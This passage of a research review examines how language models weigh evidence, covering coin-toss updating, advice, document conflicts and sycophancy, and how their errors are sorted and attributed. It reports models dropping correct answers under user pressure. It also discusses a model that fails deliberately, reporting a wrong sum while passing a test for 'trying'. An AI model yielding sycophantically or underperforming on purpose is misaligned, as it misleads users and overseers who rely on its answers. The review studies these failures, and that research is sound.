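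They also tried a steering vector, a change to the model's activations that makes it answer as if it had seen a different record. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a passage about a library left it in place. This fits the explanation, since the model had no text to reread that supported the installed belief. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted at least as well as that of a real record. That model has a different internal design, so the explanation may not apply to every kind of model.

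When three of the models reasoned before answering, they usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. This restored the weight of the 64 tosses, which then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they came as a record or a summary. Models could still miscount, and when a miscount changed the result, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that followed from its miscount in 179 of 183 cases.

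The coin task is a toy problem, chosen because it has an exact right answer, but most real evidence doesn't come as a count. Even with reasoning, the three models used different rules for a probability reported by a source, and gave it only as much weight as 3 to 9 coin tosses. There may be no correct weight for such a report, because it depends on how far the source can be trusted.

The main results also come from open-weight models that answered without reasoning. The researchers tested three commercial models only through their replies. GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but gave a summary a weight of only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 58 to 66. However, Claude reasoned before almost every answer, and its reasoning could not be switched off. So some leading assistants handle this task well. The problem could still affect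 agents whose memory systems replace old conversations with summaries, because a summary can preserve a conclusion while making it much easier or harder to overturn.

### Stubborn with its own answer, too easily moved by advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model could be too reluctant to change its answer in some cases and too ready to in others. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

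After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice that supposedly came from another language model. The advice agreed, disagreed or was blank, and the prompt included the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Experimenters can't hide the first answer from people, who remember what they said, but a model's only record of its answer is the text in its context.

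Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When Gemma received opposing advice, these rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When its first answer was visible and it received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information.

Gemma's tendency to stick with an answer it could see wasn't simply copying. In a very easy test about which of two numbers was even, Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced with a wrong one. The tendency also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. An ideal observer would, if anything, give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because only the other model's answer is new evidence.

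Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. When there are only two options, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives a simple policy: switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far more readily than that:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
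|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt included this information. Some of the switching was random, because the model sometimes changed its answer even without advice. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 1.095 times for agreeing advice. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37% and reverse the answer.

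The two biases can partly offset each other. When Gemma got opposing advice with its own answer in view, its final confidence was about 9 points too high on average. When its answer was hidden, its confidence was 30 points too low. An ordinary conversation, where the earlier answer stays visible, would therefore make the model seem to weigh evidence better than it does.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. The researchers couldn't compare o1-preview with the ideal observer because OpenAI doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. All these models are now old, and the sizes of the biases may be quite different in current ones.

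### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model may also have to weigh a document against its stored knowledge. Suppose it learned that a function takes two arguments, but the current manual in its context lists three. If the model writes two, the user may conclude that it never received the manual. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), a keynote summary, reports that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

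Models can also give the text too much weight, as the small models did when they repeated misleading passages instead of abstaining. *Task Matters* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such mixed findings. It varied the task while keeping the underlying knowledge the same, and found that conflict did little harm on tasks that required little knowledge but substantial harm on tasks that required a lot. Making a model rely more on the text, for example by repeating it, could help in some cases and hurt in others.

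How much weight a model should give a document depends on what the user wants to know. If they ask what a manual says, the manual settles the question even if it is wrong, but if they ask what is true, its reliability matters. Suppose only two answers are possible and the document's source is right 95% of the time. A model that was 90% sure of the other answer should switch to the document's, with 68% confidence. If it was 99% sure, it should keep its own answer, with about 84% confidence. A model told always to follow documents, or never to, will therefore get some of these cases wrong.

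### Giving way to a user

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user more than the evidence justifies. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even the question "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, and that explicit false claims made them change 15% to 34%. The newest models may resist pressure better. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models through scripted conversations in which a user insists, begs or flatters, and found that models that scored higher on a public capability index gave way less often (a rank correlation of −0.64 to −0.69).

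The overall rate at which models give way to users combines different failures, though. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) distinguished models that abandon an answer they can reach from models that never had one. They tested eight recent models with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and then the user pushed for a particular answer three times. When the question had a known answer, the user always pushed for a wrong one.

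The models adopted the wrong answer they were pushed to accept in only 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. Logic puzzles allowed a finer measure of difficulty, because a program could calculate the smallest number of clues needed to disprove the wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to disprove it, and 48.0% of the time when 12 or 16 clues were needed.

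The researchers then checked whether each model could solve the puzzle before anyone pushed back. They counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if the model was right in at least 80% of its other conversations about that puzzle, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. On the harder puzzles, models gave up their answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about solvable puzzles and adopted the user's answer in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about unsolvable ones. So in most of the cases that a simple score would count as sycophancy on these puzzles, the model failed to solve the puzzle and then deferred to the user.

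When two of the models were tested again with reasoning, neither adopted a pushed answer on any reasoning problem. At its maximum setting, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the harder puzzles at the first attempt, up from 24.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 100%, up from 69.9%. Claude's results leave out replies that exceeded the token limit, mostly on the largest problems. The overall figures suggest that its rate of giving way on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero, but in the conversations it finished at both settings, the rate fell by only 7.8 points.

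The way the user argued made little difference. Repeating the answer without any argument got the models to concede 15.0% of the time, and adding fallacies or emotional appeals worked slightly less often. In 84% of the cases where a model ended up conceding, it first did so after the first push. This suggests the models weren't counting each repetition as new evidence, which would have been a mistake because repeating an opinion adds no evidence for it.

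### When it is reasonable to defer

Deferring to the user can be the right choice. A user's opinion is evidence, and a model that can't solve a puzzle has little other evidence to go on. If the model is right 20% of the time and its users are right 70% of the time, it will be right more often if it accepts their answers. The experiment by Yang and colleagues can't show whether models defer more than they should, because the user was never right. A fair test would mix right and wrong suggestions in a known proportion.

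Even when a model is right to defer, it should say that it hasn't checked the answer. Otherwise the user may take its agreement as independent confirmation and become more confident without good reason.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable deference from sycophancy by changing whose opinion appeared in the prompt. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end. One version gave no opinion, another said a named person believed a particular outcome would occur, and a third expressed the same belief as the user's own, with "I believe". Any reasonable response to an opinion should already appear in the version with the named person, so they counted as sycophancy only the additional shift in probability when the opinion was the user's.

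Shifts here are measured in log odds, a scale on which a shift of 0.4 takes a probability from 60% to about 69%. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.398 towards the user's opinion and by 0.323 towards the same opinion when it was someone else's, so most of its movement was a response to opinions in general. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.551 towards the user's opinion and slightly away from the other person's, so nearly all its movement depended on whose opinion it was.

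The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the other person, which is often false. Someone who took part in a negotiation may well know more about it than a stranger. The additional shift is better evidence of sycophancy if the prompt states that both people have the same information.

Atwell and colleagues also found that giving way to the user sometimes brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer. This happened when the model had given the other evidence too little weight and the user's opinion pushed it further in the right direction. They correctly describe this as being right for the wrong reason. But they calculate the Bayesian answer without counting the user's opinion as evidence, so their measure of error can penalise a model for taking that opinion into account at all.

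### Telling misweighting from other failures

Giving evidence the wrong weight can look like missing information. A model that ignores a manual gives the same wrong answer as one that never received it, and a model that gives in to a user may look as if it never knew the answer. *SPINE* (2026), a test of long arguments with users, distinguishes giving in from not knowing by checking the model's first reply. If that reply doesn't state the correct position, the test records that the model didn't know it. A model can count as having abandoned the right answer under pressure only if it was right at first.

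One right answer could be a lucky guess, so it is safer to ask the question several times in new conversations, as the puzzle experiment in effect did. If the model is nearly always right when the user doesn't object but often wrong after the user does, the objection caused the error. If it is usually wrong even without an objection, the investigator should look for a missing fact or a limit on reasoning instead.

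The manual example needs a different test because the information is already in the context. An experimenter can first ask the model for the manual's description of the function, to check whether it can find the passage. The experimenter can then replace the function's name with an invented one in both the manual and the question. The model has learned nothing about the invented function, so it has no stored fact that conflicts with the manual. If it writes three arguments for the invented name but still writes two for the real one, it was giving its stored knowledge too much weight.

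Yielding can also look like poor reasoning when a test scores only the final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which the user objects and the model changes its final answer to the wrong option, even though its reasoning trace stays correct throughout. It reports that this is the most common failure under pressure in models that reason well. Giving such a model more room to reason may not help, since its reasoning already reached the right answer. Comparing the trace with the answer would reveal the problem, if the developer lets users read the trace.

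In other cases it is unclear whether a model misweighted the evidence or reasoned too little. More reasoning corrected the weights in the coin task, so by the usual intervention test the cause was too little reasoning. But the models' first estimates were often right, especially after a summary, and they went wrong only when combining old evidence with new. An experimenter can isolate that step by giving a model two summaries with the same share of heads, one of 8 tosses and one of 64, and then adding the same new tosses to both. The estimate based on 8 tosses should move much further. If both estimates move equally far, the model is ignoring how many tosses each summary covered, even if both first estimates were correct.

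## Sorting failures by cause at scale

An intervention test examines one failure at a time and may need dozens of runs. Testing a model on a large benchmark can produce thousands of wrong answers, too many to examine this way, so developers usually label them instead. A person or another language model can read each answer and choose a category, or software can choose one using signals in the output, such as the probabilities the model gave its words.

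People can notice a faulty question or a wrong answer key, but they read slowly. A judging model can label thousands of answers in a few hours, though it may make the same mistakes as the models it judges. Probabilities can be collected without anyone reading the answers, but they show only how uncertain the model was at each point. None of these methods involves changing something and running the model again, so a label is a hypothesis about the cause until someone tests it.

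### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for labelling errors (ErrorMap) and the list of 17 error types it produced (ErrorAtlas). They used the results of 83 models on 35 datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, tool use and code. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total.

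The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each wrong answer, it received the question, the reference answer if there was one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It listed what a right answer needs, checked the wrong answer against each requirement and quoted its evidence. Then it wrote a short label, in its own words, for the first major error. It focused on the first because early mistakes tend to cause errors in later steps.

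The model then grouped these labels. It proposed categories from one batch, revised them as it read more batches, and reviewed the final list for overlaps. Finally, it assigned each label to a single category. These are some of the results, with a last column that is not part of ErrorAtlas:

| Category | Share of errors | Some possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | Missing fact, lack of effort, misread request |
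| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | Vague prompt, limited reasoning |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | Capacity limit, small reasoning budget, lack of effort |
| Computation error | 8.5% | No calculator, small reasoning budget, no checking |
| Factual error | 5.7% | Missing fact, recall failure, false document |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% | Underconfidence, caution learned in training |

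Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to the two most common types of failure. Missing elements appeared in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets. In one case, someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained its use against Parkinson's disease, but the reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients. The judge labelled this an omitted ingredient list.

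That label accurately describes the failure but not its cause. GPT-4o may not have stored the ingredients, may have stopped too soon, or may have interpreted the request as being only about what the drug was. Asking it directly for the inactive ingredients would be a good first test.

A reasoning trace can sometimes rule out a cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Its working contained all three solutions (the orderings of 10, 10 and 1), but its final answer gave only one. The model had found the other two, so it went wrong when it wrote the answer.

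### How far to trust the labels

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 91% of the judge's explanations. Given a choice between the assigned category and a random one, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Neither test is very demanding, because a plausible explanation can still be false and a random category is often plainly wrong.

To check consistency, the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, ran it again and compared 100 of the new labels with the old ones by hand. In 25 cases the new label was for a different error. The list of categories was more stable, since a rerun with a larger sample and a reworded prompt reproduced 88% of it. A smaller model with half the original sample reproduced only 52%, though it found eight of the ten most common types.

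The share of errors that a cause seems to explain also depends on the categories available. When people analysed GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, they attributed 35% to a lack of specific knowledge. ErrorMap gave a similar breakdown when it built categories for that test alone. But when the researchers applied the 17 general categories to errors on MMLU-Pro and two other hard tests, only 3% were classified as factual errors. Part of the gap is because one of the added tests is purely mathematical and the models were different. The "Incorrect identification" category, which contained 12% of the errors, may also include some that a person would attribute to missing knowledge.

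### Symptoms and causes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys published research and sorts failures along two axes. One is the kind of reasoning the task requires. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with the physical world, informal reasoning covers intuitive and social judgment, and formal reasoning covers logic, mathematics and code.

The other axis is the type of failure. Fundamental failures usually come from the architecture of language models and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in particular domains, and robustness issues appear when small changes to a question change the result.

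This second axis mixes causes, locations and symptoms. "Fundamental" refers to a failure's cause, "application-specific" to where it occurs, and "robustness" to a symptom. A failure can therefore belong in more than one category. The survey describes cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to the order of information in a prompt, as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. Song and colleagues trace these biases to human writing in the training data, the architecture and the people who rate answers during training. Better data or different raters might therefore reduce a bias without changing the architecture, so "fundamental" may overstate how permanent it is.

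One way to tell whether a label names a cause is to ask what repair it implies. If the label is "missing fact", the repair is to supply the fact. "Missing required element" doesn't identify a specific repair, because the right one depends on why the element is missing. "Fundamental" implies that the model needs a new architecture, which few people can try.

### Why agreement between annotators is not enough

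Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used labels that sound much more like causes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered trivia, mathematics and logic questions, some of them in Marathi, and stated their confidence before and after each answer. Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers into three groups:

- **Knowledge gap:** the model lacked the information or openly hedged between alternatives.
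- **Hallucinated knowledge:** the model confidently made up facts or misused a theorem.
- **Reasoning failure:** the reasoning was flawed, but the model made nothing up.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators used each label a third of the time, they would agree on a third of the answers by chance. A kappa of 0.92 would then mean they agreed on about 189 of the 200 answers.

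Confidence was highest for hallucinated answers, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. It was lowest for reasoning failures, with knowledge gaps in between. The change in confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

The definitions produce part of this result. An answer has to sound confident to count as hallucinated, and one that openly hedges counts as a knowledge gap, so models would be expected to state more confidence in the hallucinated answers. Kale also capped outputs at 450 tokens, which is very little for a hard mathematics problem, so some of the reasoning failures may have been answers cut off by the limit.

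High agreement between annotators shows that they can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition identifies the cause, because they may be missing the same information. In the invoice example, two annotators who saw only the folder of five invoices and the model's total of 6,915 euros would agree that the model had made an addition error. That error explains 100 euros of the shortfall, but they would miss the cause of the other 1,400, which was an invoice missing from the folder.

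The label "knowledge gap" has a similar problem, because annotators can't tell a missing fact from a recall failure by reading a wrong answer.

When expert annotators often disagree about a label, counts based on it deserve little trust. For example, in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, four expert annotators reached a kappa of only 0.398 on whether the agents had grounded their statements.

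### Signals of uncertainty in the trace

Thoria and colleagues sort failures without reading them. Their software records the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each step of a reasoning trace and calculates five signals from them. One is the gap between the two most probable tokens. With probabilities of 90% and 5%, the gap is 85 percentage points, but with 48% and 45% it is only 3, and the model came close to writing something else. Another is the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. The other three measure the overall spread of the probabilities, the model's confidence in its top token and the share of tokens that nearly tie with it.

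A simple classifier then learns to predict from these signals whether the final answer is wrong. The researchers gave it the first 128 tokens of each trace, then longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, then the whole trace. In what they call committed failure, the classifier predicts best from an opening, supposedly because the model has already settled on a wrong approach and the later text adds only noise. In persistent uncertainty, it predicts best from the whole trace.

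They tested this in 23 settings, each mostly one model on one benchmark, and report that their predictions held in 20 (all 14 committed settings and six of the nine persistent ones). But they counted a setting as committed only if some opening beat the whole trace, which is also what they predicted for committed settings, so those 14 could hardly have failed. They also used whichever opening worked best, and the best of several will sometimes win by luck. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the committed settings the advantage could have been zero.

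These labels describe a whole setting, so they can't diagnose a single wrong answer. They also indicate when a failure becomes detectable, but not why it happened. A model might settle early on a wrong path because it had learned a false fact or misread the question.

The distinction could still help a developer decide whether a majority vote over repeated answers is worth the extra computation. On GPQA, however, agreement among 15 answers identified failures far better than the token signals did, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42.

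### Whether labelled behaviours predict right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether the behaviours that people look for in a trace go along with correct answers. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. For each behaviour, the researchers compared accuracy in the traces that showed it with accuracy in those that didn't. These are the differences for text-only models:

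| Labelled behaviour | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 points |
| Correcting an earlier step | +12.4 points |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 point |
| Expressing doubt | −13.9 points |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often than ordinary assistants, but the two groups were about equally likely to show well-calibrated confidence. A reasoning trace can therefore look more careful without being more likely to end in a right answer.

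The 79.6-point difference is suspiciously large. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues note that it seldom applied this label to lucky guesses, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. Hiding the correct answer from it would be a better check. The difference was 31 points when the researchers compared several traces for the same question from one small reasoning model, which controls for question difficulty.

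A flaw in a trace doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On one mathematics test, reasoning models were right in 40.8% of the traces in which GPT-4o had found at least one failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary assistants. These figures are somewhat inflated, because lucky guesses count as failures and are right by definition. But because some flaws are harmless, a flaw found in a trace with a wrong answer may not have caused the error.

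The researchers also tried to produce the useful behaviours by telling a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant domain knowledge and recognise missing information. Its accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Telling it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show which behaviour helped. With the first prompt, well-matched confidence became only slightly more common, from 58.6% to 62.0% of traces, and recognising missing information became less common. Expressions of doubt fell much more, from 55.0% to 33.8%.

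### Finding the step where an agent failed

An agent's run can have many steps, and several agents may pass work to each other, so an investigator has to find where a run went wrong as well as why. The best-known set of labels for failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues developed MAST's 14 failure modes from 150 traces with help from expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model then labelled 1,642 traces.

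MAST sorts failures into three groups: faulty system design, such as unclear roles; poor coordination between agents; and inadequate checking of the result. These groups show where to look, but inadequate checking could come from low effort, overconfidence or having no tool to check with. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers can't tell from a system's design alone which of MAST's 14 failures to expect. A newer taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels per failure because causes can interact. That seems better than ErrorAtlas's rule of one category per error.

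Locating the responsible step is much harder than naming a type of failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test based on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than chance. Newer models may do better than these 2025 figures.

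Sorting failures is difficult partly because judging models can lack information about the run. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that they had trouble identifying timeouts and software exceptions when they were given a run's final response but no signals from the running system. Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem either, since *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations, before further processing, only weakly separate the steps that cause failures from other steps.

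*DeFA* (2026) asks a judging model whether correcting a given step would have turned the failure into a success. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had. But the judging model only predicts the effect of a correction, and nobody reruns the agents to check the prediction.

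*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the agent with one step resampled and measures how the outcomes change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) likewise calls for carrying out the change instead of imagining it.

Restarting a failed run from an early step also gives every later step another chance, so a successful rerun doesn't prove that the early step caused the failure. Suppose the agent makes a fatal mistake at step 6 in half of its runs and does everything else correctly. Restarting a failed run from either step 2 or step 6 will then succeed half the time, but restarting from step 7 never will, which points to step 6. *Causal Agent Replay* has a rule for this problem and a method for steps that matter only in combination. Its evidence so far comes from synthetic cases in which the researchers knew the true cause.

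### Testing a label by its repair

Even correctly identifying the step where an agent went wrong leaves the cause unknown. At step 6, for example, the agent may have lacked a file, reasoned badly or skipped a check. To test the first explanation, an investigator can restart the run from that step with the file supplied and compare the success rate with that of plain restarts from the same point.

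The same method can test the labels on thousands of ordinary wrong answers. Suppose a judge labels 100 failures "missing information" and 100 "limited reasoning". An experimenter reruns all 200 unchanged, then again with the relevant documents added. If the unchanged rerun fixes 20 in each group, while the documents fix 70 of the "missing information" failures and 25 of the others, the label is good at identifying failures that documents can fix. If the documents fix 70 in each group, the label is useless for choosing a repair, even if annotators agreed on it. Simhi and colleagues' labels for known and unknown facts did well in a similar test, because asking for factual answers fixed far more errors on known facts than on unknown ones.

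The experimenter should also try the repair on answers that were already right, because it may make some of them wrong, as adding definitions did in Wu and Xiao's contract questions. Success with one label is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own test.

Testing every label can take more model calls than assigning them. Building ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 model calls, while running 50 failures from each of its 17 categories ten times with a repair and ten times without would take 17,000. It makes sense to start with the labels that would justify an expensive repair, such as moving to a larger model.

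## Whether the causes apply to a system without stable goals

A label such as "lack of effort" can help predict which repair will work and still be a misleading description. Saying that a person made too little effort ordinarily implies that they were trying to do something and could have tried harder. Saying that they "knew better" implies that they had the right answer in mind and acted against it. Both phrases assume a single agent whose goals persist over time.

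A language model may not have stable goals. Its weights stay fixed, but its behavior depends largely on the request, and random sampling can produce different behavior in two runs of the same request. Suppose an agent opens all five invoices in one run and only three in the next. Only the weights carry over between the runs, so it isn't obvious that the second run fell short of anything the model was trying to do.

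### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give "trying" a meaning that doesn't require will or intention. They count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task. On their account, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, in which it would reliably succeed when it tried.

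The part about trying is needed because a model can be right by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the right sum without adding. Harding and Sharadin would detect this by changing the input. A model that is adding should change its answer if the user replaces 23 with 24, but not if the user rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add, even if its answer is wrong.

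An experimenter evaluates a capability by asking many questions under several sets of conditions and discarding the outputs that weren't attempts. The model has the capability if the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions. Separating attempts from successes explains some familiar results. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training on human ratings can make a model attempt hate speech far less often without removing its ability to write it.

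Harding and Sharadin also identify a model with the mathematical function that its weights compute, and treat the sampling method and any hidden instructions as background conditions. On this view, two runs with different prompts are runs of the same model, whether or not any agent persists between them, but further training produces a different model.

### Whether the account separates inability from disengagement

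The test for trying separates inability from refusal, but it can't measure effort because it only determines what the output was aimed at. In the invoice example, a model that adds the column once and makes a mistake is still trying to add, since its total would change if an amount changed. The same is true of a model that adds the column twice.

Under the rest of the definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in at least one set of conditions. If the model reliably gets the total right once the request mentions an auditor, its earlier failure wasn't due to inability. But a larger token budget or a clearer prompt could have shown the same thing, so the definition separates inability from the other causes without distinguishing among them. Identifying disengagement still requires a separate intervention test.

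Deliberate failure can also pass the test for trying. A model might add correctly but always report one more than the sum. It would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the question was worded. A model with a persistent arithmetic error would behave the same way. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish activities that look identical from outside, and they suggest examining the model's internal computation in such cases.

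A bigger practical problem is random variation. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over six wrong ones. An experimenter asks the question in two wordings and keeps only the answers that agree. Both answers are right 16% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 6% of the time, so 73% of the kept answers are right. The filter discards most of the failed attempts as if they weren't attempts, which makes the model look much more capable than it is. The experimenter could avoid this by collecting many answers to each wording and comparing how they are distributed. Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one possible version and warn against drawing conclusions about a model that attempts very few questions.

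Philosophers have an older objection to defining ability by what would happen if someone tried. Suppose training ensured that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some suitable action be practically available. For a language model, availability could mean the probability of producing text that counts as the action. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the objection still applies to definitions based on trying, including the amended one.

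This matters for diagnosis when a model never attempts a task under any conditions tested. If an agent never searches the mail folder, whatever the prompt, there are no attempts to score, so there is no evidence that it could have found the missing invoice if it had tried.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

How much a model's failures vary from run to run is something researchers can measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which repeats in every sample, and variance, which changes between samples:

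error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

The simplest version scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and takes the average squared distance from 1 as the error. Compare two models that are both right 40% of the time overall:

| | Right 40% of the time on every question | Always right on the same 40% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bias² | 0.36 | 0.60 |
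| Variance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Incoherence | 0.4 | 0 |

The model in the middle column averages 0.4 on each question. This is 0.6 short of a perfect score, and the square of that shortfall is 0.36. Its scores also vary around that average, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The model in the last column has no variance because it gets the same result every time.

With this scoring, incoherence is the chance that the model succeeds if someone picks one of its failures at random and runs the same question again. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question has an incoherence of 0.9, so a model can become much better and more "incoherent" at the same time.

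Hägele and colleagues used squared error for SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software and unit tests check the result. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so it also shows whether the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Those questions came from GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set about risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

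Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning trace or, for agents, the number of actions taken. Harder questions tend to have longer traces, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median traces were substantially more incoherent than the rest but about as accurate. Raising the reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered incoherence on GPQA in every model except Sonnet 4. These findings are compatible because a budget applies to all runs, whereas an unusually long run under a fixed budget may be one in which the model got into difficulty.

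Incoherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Small networks were also trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

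Averaging several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, but left bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four scores would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave the squared bias at 0.36. Averaging works better for questions than for actions, because an agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion by averaging that run with others.

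### What the incoherence measure leaves open

The word "incoherence" caused much of the criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with almost no errors could score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the term had confused people, and the current version of the "Hot Mess" paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

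RobertM also argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell as model size increased in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, replied that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings and that results in the third were mixed. One of the two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations, which is weak evidence about how language models fail. Sohl-Dickstein considers the link between incoherence and task length far more robust than any link with size.

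For diagnosis, RobertM's most useful objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests they were aiming for a different one. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but a lack of ability and a wrong aim need different repairs. If an invoice is missing, the total will be too low in every run, but that isn't evidence that the model prefers low totals.

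The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers may also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. Answers would then vary more after long traces because of the questions, whichever model answered. Comparing long and short traces on the same question doesn't rule this out.

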